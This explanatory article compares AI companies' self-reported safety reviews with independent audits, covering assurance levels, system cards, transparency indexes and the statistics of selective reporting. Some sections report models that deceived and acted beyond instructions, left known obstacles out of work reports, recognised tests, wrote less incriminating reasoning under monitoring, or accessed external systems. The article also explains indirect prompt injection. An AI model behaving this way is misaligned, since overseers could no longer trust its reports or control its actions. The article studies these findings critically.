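# Self-Reported Safety Reviews and Independent Audits of AI Products

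## What self-review and independent audit mean

Companies that make AI products test them for safety and publish some of the results, usually in a system card or model card released with the product. A self-review is a safety assessment that a company carries out on its own product, whether or not it publishes the results. In an independent audit, a body that the company does not control checks the company's claims or practices against written requirements, using evidence the public cannot see. Banks, airlines and food producers have had outside auditors for decades, but AI companies mostly have not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of the most capable models had the same access as any ordinary user.

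Suppose a chatbot maker publishes a claim that its product answers suicidal users safely in 99% of cases. Several parties could check the claim, and they would learn quite different things about it. The company's own staff could run the test again. A school district considering the product could try it out. A journalist could open an account and pose as a user in crisis. A hired firm could ask for the test messages, the answers, the grading instructions and a list of the tests that the company ran but didn't report. A regulator might be able to demand the same things by law.

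In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that its three newest models at the time responded appropriately to 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It also reported that in longer conversations, where a user reveals more gradually, two of those models responded appropriately in only 86% and 78% of scenarios. Anthropic built the tests and set the standard for an appropriate answer, so readers have to take its word on both.

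### First, second and third parties

Checks are usually sorted by who does them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines three categories. In a first-party assessment, the provider of a product checks it. In a second-party assessment, the checker has an interest in the product as a user or on behalf of users, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator that protects consumers. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. For the 99% claim, the company's safety team would be a first party, the school district a second party and an independent testing laboratory a third party.

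Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. A consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is still a first party, despite not being on staff. A contract alone does not determine whether an auditor is independent, and ISO/IEC cautions against confusing the terms first, second and third party with the parties to a contract.

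Writers on AI use terms such as "second party" and "third party" differently, and they disagree most about the most common arrangement, in which the company hires an outside firm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls that firm a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and uses "third-party" for those the company did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to the older usage. Its second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency that buys an AI product, and its third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts even a different team inside the same company as a second party.

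| Who does the checking | ISO/IEC | *Outsider Oversight* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm the company hires but does not control | Third party | Third party, though the fee leads some to deny that it is "external" | Second party | External |
| A regulator | Second party | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| A consumer group | Second party | Not conventionally an auditor | Third party | Third party |

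NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, quotes three advocacy groups who warned against regulation that relies mainly on first-party and second-party auditing. By "second-party" they meant contracted vendors, which could well be third parties under the ISO/IEC definitions. So when a company announces a "third-party audit", readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether the company chose the auditor. They learn more by asking who controlled the work and what evidence the auditor saw.

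### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. To evaluate the chatbot, somebody sends it a set of messages, grades the answers and tallies the results. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. A red teamer might hide a request for methods of self-harm in a short story, or build up to it over fifty friendly messages. Brundage and colleagues draw on penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses.

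The two activities test different things. Ten successful attacks do not refute the 99% figure, because the attackers were looking for failures. A red team that finds no failures also proves little, since the result depends on its members' skill.

An audit compares the auditor's findings with requirements set beforehand. This is the main difference between an audit and an evaluation, which can produce a score of 99% without anyone having decided whether 99% is good enough. An auditor may well use evaluations and red teaming as part of the audit.

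Certification is a third party's formal statement, issued after the checking, that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. When a company issues such a statement about itself, the ISO/IEC term is a "declaration". A certificate applies only to its stated scope and carries no legal guarantee of its own. Certification schemes for AI differ considerably in what they examine.

Standards bodies define inspection as examining something to decide whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement if necessary. Anyone competent can do it. When a regulator inspects, though, the law sets the requirements and often lets the regulator demand documents and impose penalties. A private auditor who is denied access can only qualify the audit opinion, refuse to give one, or resign.

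### Claim, criteria, evidence, opinion

Any audit has these four parts. They come from what accountants call an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner checks information so that other people can rely on it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' 2022 edition, the practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" and then expresses a conclusion about information that someone has measured against criteria.

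The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Safely in 99% of cases" is not yet specific enough, because it leaves out which version of the product was tested, who the users were, and what counts as a case. An auditor would press the company to restate it, perhaps as "In the March version of the app, clinicians rated 2,970 of 3,000 test conversations with suicidal users as safe."

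Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and here they have to define a safe answer. They must settle, for example, whether a helpline number is enough and whether one bad reply makes a conversation of forty messages unsafe. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the board that writes international auditing standards, explains that suitable criteria for sustainability reports produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A rule that counted every reply with a helpline number as safe would fail on completeness at least. If an auditor accepted the rule anyway, the audit could be honest but nearly worthless. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar worry about empty claims, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and argue that auditors should also hold companies to outside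 standards.

Accountants call the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If the company tested 300 messages and found three failures, the measured failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With 3,000 messages and 30 failures, the interval narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. Both intervals are valid only if the test messages are a random sample of what suicidal users write. If employees made the messages up, adding more of them doesn't make the sample representative, and the auditor needs other evidence that they resemble real ones.

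The auditor also looks for what is missing. Under the accountants' definition, misstatements include omissions and can be deliberate or accidental. For example, if the criteria called for scores on both single messages and long conversations, a company that published its 99% score on the first but withheld its 78% score on the second would have a misstated report, even though the published number was correct. An auditor could find the omission in the company's test records, but a member of the public could not know about it from reading the report.

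The opinion is the auditor's conclusion about the claim. The auditor reaches it either by checking the company's own measurements (an attestation engagement) or by doing the measuring (a direct engagement). In an attestation engagement, the self-review is what the auditor audits. NTIA accordingly says that internal assessments may be a main focus of independent evaluators' work, to the extent that companies make them available.

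### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can both approve the 99% figure but give very different levels of assurance. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute, from limited assurance, which is substantially lower. Readers can tell which one they are getting from the wording of the opinion. In the model wordings from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance writes that "in our opinion" the company's assertion is reasonably stated. A practitioner giving limited assurance writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the information.

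The second sentence is weaker because the practitioner does less work to support it. They run fewer or different tests, or take smaller samples, but apply the same threshold for what counts as material. For limited assurance on the chatbot, the auditor might interview the test team and regrade fifty conversations. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might regrade a large random sample, trace the transcripts back to the system's logs and confirm that the tested version was the one on sale. These are illustrations, as neither accounting term comes with a fixed list of procedures for AI.

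Limited assurance also covers a wide range of checking, from the least that is still meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance. ICAEW compares it with the half-year review of a listed company's accounts, in which the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for unusual movements in the figures. That light check works because the same auditor has recently examined the full accounts and knows the bookkeeping. An auditor checking a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet has no such background to rely on. AI safety scores look much more like the carbon footprint, because the measures are new, companies often devise them in-house, and there are no separate records to compare them with. An auditor who did little more than ask questions would have weak grounds for any opinion on them.

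The terms can also mislead readers who know them from accounting. Accountants ordinarily reserve "audit" for financial accounts, where it implies reasonable assurance, and use "review" for a limited-assurance check. Outside practitioners do both, so a "safety review" by an AI company's own employees is neither an audit nor a review in the accounting sense. Brundage and colleagues apply the accountants' idea of levels of assurance to AI by defining four AI Assurance Levels, and caution that audits at the lower levels are less likely to catch fraud than honest mistakes.

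### Testing from the outside

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot without the maker's permission. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, did this with Claude, using free and paid consumer accounts and switching web search and memory on and off. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude showed them crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

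Such a test is useful because the testers use the product as the public does and the company has no say over what they publish. If Claude had given one of them instructions for self-harm, the transcript would have proved that this failure can happen, whatever the company's own figures were.

It would not have shown how often it happens, which is what the 99% claim is about. Outside testers can estimate a rate for their own messages, but they cannot see the company's messages or find out whether it ran the test five times and reported the best result. They also cannot see whether an employee warned about a weakness before launch and what the managers then decided. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about public information in general, which they say rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Companies use some systems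 only internally, so those systems never reach the public.

The company has inside access but a conflict of interest, while an outside tester is independent but lacks that access. An independent audit is meant to give one reviewer both access and independence. Some writers use "audit" more loosely to include tests without inside access, which *Pragmatic auditing* calls "black box audits." The name is harmless as long as nobody mistakes a black box audit for a check of the company's records.

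### The model, the product and the organisation

The 99% claim is also ambiguous about what was safe. A model is the trained system that produces the text. A product is the model plus everything around it, such as filters, age checks and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). An auditor can examine either of these, or the organisation behind them, including its staff, its security and how it decides when something is ready for release.

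Anthropic's figures of 98.6% to 99.3% come from tests of its models without the system prompt, which the company left out to see the models' underlying tendencies more clearly. Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, added the system prompt and a classifier (a small model that scans conversations) that could bring up a banner with helplines. Users' experience there may have been better than the figures suggest, but the figures don't measure it.

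A model and a product built on it can differ enough to change the result of a safety review. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some of the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed the problem. An audit of claude.ai after those updates might have found little wrong. But another company that builds a companionship app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its users would not benefit from Anthropic's. Anthropic also measured the effect of safety instructions on claude.ai with Claude Opus 5, and found that they improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the bare model available to developers through the API.

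Results for one part of an organisation don't carry over to the whole organisation either. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. A company's best-known chatbot may be well controlled while a version for one large customer has looser safeguards. Its public service may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis.

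That is sensible for risks like theft or secret internal use. It is less helpful to a parent or school that wants to know about one app, because a company with careful procedures can still release a bad version of it. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. Even an opinion about a single product can become outdated within days, since a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt may change how the chatbot answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply.

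## How a company reviews its own AI product

A company can test its product before outsiders have access to it and again after every change. OpenAI published several accounts of how it prepared GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model it released on 3 September 2026, so readers can follow most steps of a self-review in them.

### From a list of risks to a published report

The company first lists the harms it will look for. Safety staff usually draw up the list, and for the most serious harms they work from a published policy. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

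Events can lead a company to give a risk higher priority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test.

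Staff then choose the tests and decide what counts as passing. For everyday harms, the main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are its "Production Benchmarks". OpenAI modelled these on difficult conversations with real users, focusing on cases that its existing models did not handle well. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's own safety policies allow. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also retires tests that have become too easy, which is sensible but makes it hard to compare a product's results over the years. OpenAI advises against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards.

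A pass mark can be a fixed level or a comparison with the previous model. Most of the headline results for GPT-6 Astra are comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These show that the new model is better, but not whether either model is good enough. OpenAI did introduce a "blocking" evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, which an Astra model must pass before staff can use it internally. The public knows that this evaluation exists but not what result counts as a pass.

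OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks on the model alone but left the protections for under-18s on when it tested answers to teenagers, so some scores in the card are for the model and others are for something closer to a product. It also tested jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Other AI models wrote the fixed set of attacks. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so that Astra could not do well just by having learned that attacker's patterns.

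If the results are bad, the company adds safeguards or retrains the model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that further tests had put the model at the Critical level, which called for stronger safeguards. Much of that work was already under way. eWeek had reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model, set up monitoring that alerts employees who can stop a task, and halted internal work that did not yet comply. Outsiders can read descriptions of these measures but have to trust OpenAI that they work as described.

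The company then retests the product, because a fix can fail or cause a new problem. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and used its newest automated attackers to search for others. It also measured how often Astra refused harmless requests, since a model can look safer by refusing more requests of every kind. A system card mostly shows the final version's scores and few of the earlier failed attempts.

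Senior managers usually make the release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can review the decision. All of them are part of OpenAI. Managers can also choose how to release a model and to whom. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

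Finally, the company decides what to publish, subject to the few laws that require publication, and it can revise the report later. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September, including the 9th, when it removed a chart that it considered confusing and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On the 22nd, nearly three weeks after release, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. People who relied on the first version of the card therefore had the wrong health scores. Anthropic published corrections two days after the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including corrections to several figures labelled with the wrong model's name. Publishing change logs, as the companies did, is good practice.

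### The kinds of report

Companies publish five main kinds of document about their own safety work.

| Document | Subject | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Intended uses, test results, known limits |
| System card | A model or product and its safeguards | Risk ratings, test results, safeguards, some results from invited outsiders |
| Annual responsible-AI report | The whole company over a year | Policies, training, tools, review procedures, case studies |
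| Frontier safety framework | The company's rules for its most capable models | Dangerous capabilities, thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires |
| Risk report | The danger from a company's models at a given date | An argument from test results and safeguards to an overall level of risk |

The model card is the oldest of these. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a document of a page or two in which developers would state what a model was for, what data had gone into it, and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age or skin type. System cards are now much longer. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on the Preparedness Framework comes after seventy pages. A long card can still omit some of the original topics. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,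 describes the card for Claude Fable 5 as lengthy but lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Companies don't use the names "model card" and "system card" consistently. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse, a "system card" for GPT-6 Cyber, and several addenda, which cover variants or updates of models that already have cards. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and repeats many of the original card's headings.

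A company can have more than one framework. OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework also remains in force. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training. When a company says it has followed its framework, readers therefore need to know which one it means.

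Risk reports and system cards also overlap. A system card accompanies a release, whereas a risk report weighs the evidence on whether a company's models, as it uses and sells them, could cause serious harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, describes the card's section on alignment risk as an update "as a delta", meaning that it reports the change from an earlier assessment. Readers who want the full argument need to read the earlier assessment too.

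### What evidence a reader gets

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the company's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It reports that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra meets the threshold "rather than dodging". An admission like this is easier to believe than a reassurance, although a high rating also advertises a capable model. The rating for Sol deserves more scrutiny, since a model below a threshold may need fewer safeguards. The card names the tests behind these ratings. An outsider would also want to know how close Sol came to the threshold and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability.

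OpenAI also reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, a coding agent might say that a program is finished without mentioning that it never got one part to run. This disclosure is useful to customers, and a company that wanted only to advertise would have left it out. The similar test results are harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves better during tests will get scores that overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Mowshowitz therefore reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't establish this, but OpenAI's finding about test awareness is a good reason not to assume they reflect the model's usual behaviour.

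Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a third example, an exploratory biology test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have found the answers in published papers, but readers also cannot rerun the test. With only 21 results, the score is also imprecise. If a model called 15 of 21 independent results correctly, its score would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 86%.

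OpenAI gave more data for some claims in the September card for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model's resistance to indirect prompt injection had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. In such an attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.21%, that chance is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how repeated attempts can carry a substantial risk even when average resistance is 99.79%. OpenAI used related automated attackers, under the name GPT-Red, for both training and testing, so some of the gain could reflect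 the model's familiarity with their methods. It also had an outside firm, Gray Swan, test the model's resistance to prompt injection.

That card also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI reported in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If the flagging relied on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags could have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the public, includes both findings but does not connect them. An auditor could have people read a random sample of each model's unflagged tasks and compare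 the rates of missed misbehaviour.

Microsoft and Google also publish annual reports on responsible AI. In its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in May 2024, Microsoft said that it had released 30 responsible-AI tools and that teams building generative AI applications had to map and measure the risks. Readers can look up many of the tools, but their number reflects effort and doesn't show that any product became safer. An outsider would need the records of individual reviews to find out whether teams followed the requirement, and whether a review ever changed or stopped a product. Annual reports are still useful for learning who is responsible for what, which system cards seldom cover, but a school choosing a chatbot would learn more from that chatbot's system card.

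### What a company can do that outsiders cannot

An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't run many of these tests. A customer can't remove the filters to see how the model behaves without them, or replay thousands of the company's internal tasks. The company's engineers also know how they trained the model, so they know which attacks it has already seen. They can test a version and change it the same day, without negotiating access or waiting for a contract. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its procedures, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. An outsider who starts testing only at public release misses the period when the company may already be using the model internally.

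Insiders can also act on what they find, while outside testers can only report it. OpenAI's tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, so before releasing the models, the company changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests.

OpenAI used this power more drastically in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had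 expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A model that exceeds its instructions can do the most damage before anyone notices when it is working this way.

News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Ray and Gangwar wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay and attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Either way, employees found a problem before any customer had the product, and managers called off the planned launch because of it. The decision may have been easier than it looks, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and so still had a new flagship to sell.

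On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also proposed a more demanding form of self-review in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

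Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI judged this fault tolerable but GPT-6.1 Astra's deception intolerable. Both judgments may well have been right, but to check them an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the level of deception at which OpenAI refuses to release a model.

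## What company safety reports leave out

Researchers have measured the gaps in company reports by listing facts that a company could publish and counting how many it does. The broadest of these counts, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its effects on users. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each, including whether a company reports its tests for risks, gives outsiders enough detail to repeat them, and discloses how much energy it used in training. The companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

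The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so it seems to have dropped steeply in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. But companies scored in earlier years also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. At least one of them, AI21 Labs, clearly became more secretive, since it published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

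Most companies report safety tests, but often in too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the questions in training.

The gaps are larger for finished products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or editing files with little supervision. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results. Only four agents had their own system card. The rest had at most a card for the underlying model, which doesn't cover the tools, memory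 and permissions the agent adds.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that completes tasks without stopping for approval. Security researchers showed in 2025 that it was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it and no outside testing commissioned by the company. HubSpot, which sells business software, named the firm that had tried to break into its agents but did not publish the firm's methods or results.

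Some subjects are missing even from long reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers graded the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. A report got 0 for a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64.

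That comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for papers on each subject, and a paper about bias will cover bias in detail. A release report gets a zero for every subject it skips. The seven subjects also leave out biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the largest developers cover in many pages.

In the team's ten interviews, developers gave reasons for the gaps. One said that evaluations often ran only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". On environmental impact, another said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out how many people labelled the data or what those people earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports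 mentioned this work, and outside sources had almost nothing on it either.

### What a disclosure score cannot show

These indexes can reward a company for disclosing a badly designed test and penalize it for keeping a careful one private, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than Google's. The total also counts very different facts equally, so reporting the water used in training earns as much credit as reporting tests for risks. Scores depend partly on the effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect.

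The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to grade companies' actual practices. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

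These grades still depend on what the companies chose to reveal. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor safety practices from poor disclosure, so DeepSeek's F could mean that the company does little safety work, that it publishes little, or both.

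The experts could choose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. At least one indicator has more to do with a company's politics than its practices. It records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The index is useful as informed opinion about the public record, but its grades aren't inspection results.

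### Promises and late reports

Published evidence can also show whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having testers attack the companies' models, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

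The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had had only about five months to act. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give the figure as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the scores they report for individual companies.)

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. The high scores also need careful reading. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that generate them and automatically got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even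 though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote those models. But OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not get the point for reporting limitations.

Companies have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said the model wouldn't get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

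Google's explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's explanation has some support in the White House commitments, which applied only to models more powerful than the best existing ones. That limit makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, but less sense for everyday harms, because a weaker model can still give terrible advice to a suicidal user.

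### Publishing the best of ten results

A company can mislead readers with a safety report that is on time and contains nothing false. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 2% of prompts. The company runs ten test sets of 200 prompts each and publishes only the best result. Each set will contain four failures on average, but some will contain fewer by luck.

The best of the ten sets has at least *k* failures only when all ten do. If the sets are independent, the probability of this is P(*X* ≥ *k*)¹⁰, where *X* is the number of failures in one set. Adding up these probabilities for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of failures in the best set. The first four terms are about 0.837, 0.392, 0.069 and 0.004, and the rest are negligible. The total is 1.30 failures in 200 prompts, so the company can expect to publish a failure rate of about 0.65%, a third of the true rate.

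| Failures in the best set | Published failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 2 | 1% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 2% or higher | Under 1% |

The published rate is almost certain to be too low, and calculating the margin of error won't always keep a reader from being misled. If the best set has no failures, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 1.8%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is valid for a single test, but the reader doesn't know that there were nine others.

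A pass mark can fail in the same way. If the company requires a failure rate of 1% or less, this chatbot has a 24% chance of passing on one test set. If the company keeps testing until the chatbot passes, it has a 93% chance of passing within ten attempts.

This can happen without the company intending it. An engineer might try ten wordings of the system prompt that make no real difference to safety, choose the one with the best score and report that score in good faith. The company can avoid this by reporting all ten results or by testing the chosen version again on new prompts. Together, the ten sets would contain about 40 failures in 2,000 prompts, a rate of 2%, with an interval from about 1.5% to 2.7%. Larger test sets also help. With 2,000 prompts in each, the best of ten would show a failure rate of about 1.5%.

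No published evidence shows that an AI company has picked its results in this way, but outsiders usually couldn't tell from a system card if one had.

### Will silence give a company away?

Some economists would expect much of this problem to solve itself. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers of good products will disclose their quality, and that buyers will then assume the worst about the products of sellers who don't.

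Suppose that chatbots' failure rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and that each company knows its own rate. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every chatbot fails 5% of the time, so any company with a lower rate gains by publishing it. The remaining companies then have rates between 5% and 10%, so customers assume 7.5%. Now the companies between 5% and 7.5% gain by publishing too, and customers raise their estimate for the rest to 8.75%. This continues until all but the worst companies have a reason to publish, even without a law requiring it.

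The argument depends on customers trusting what companies publish, either because they can check it or because somebody punishes lies. Otherwise, a company with a 9% failure rate can announce 1%. Customers learn to ignore such announcements, so a company that does have a 1% rate gains nothing by publishing it. Customers also have to know that a company is withholding a result and care enough to hold its silence against it.

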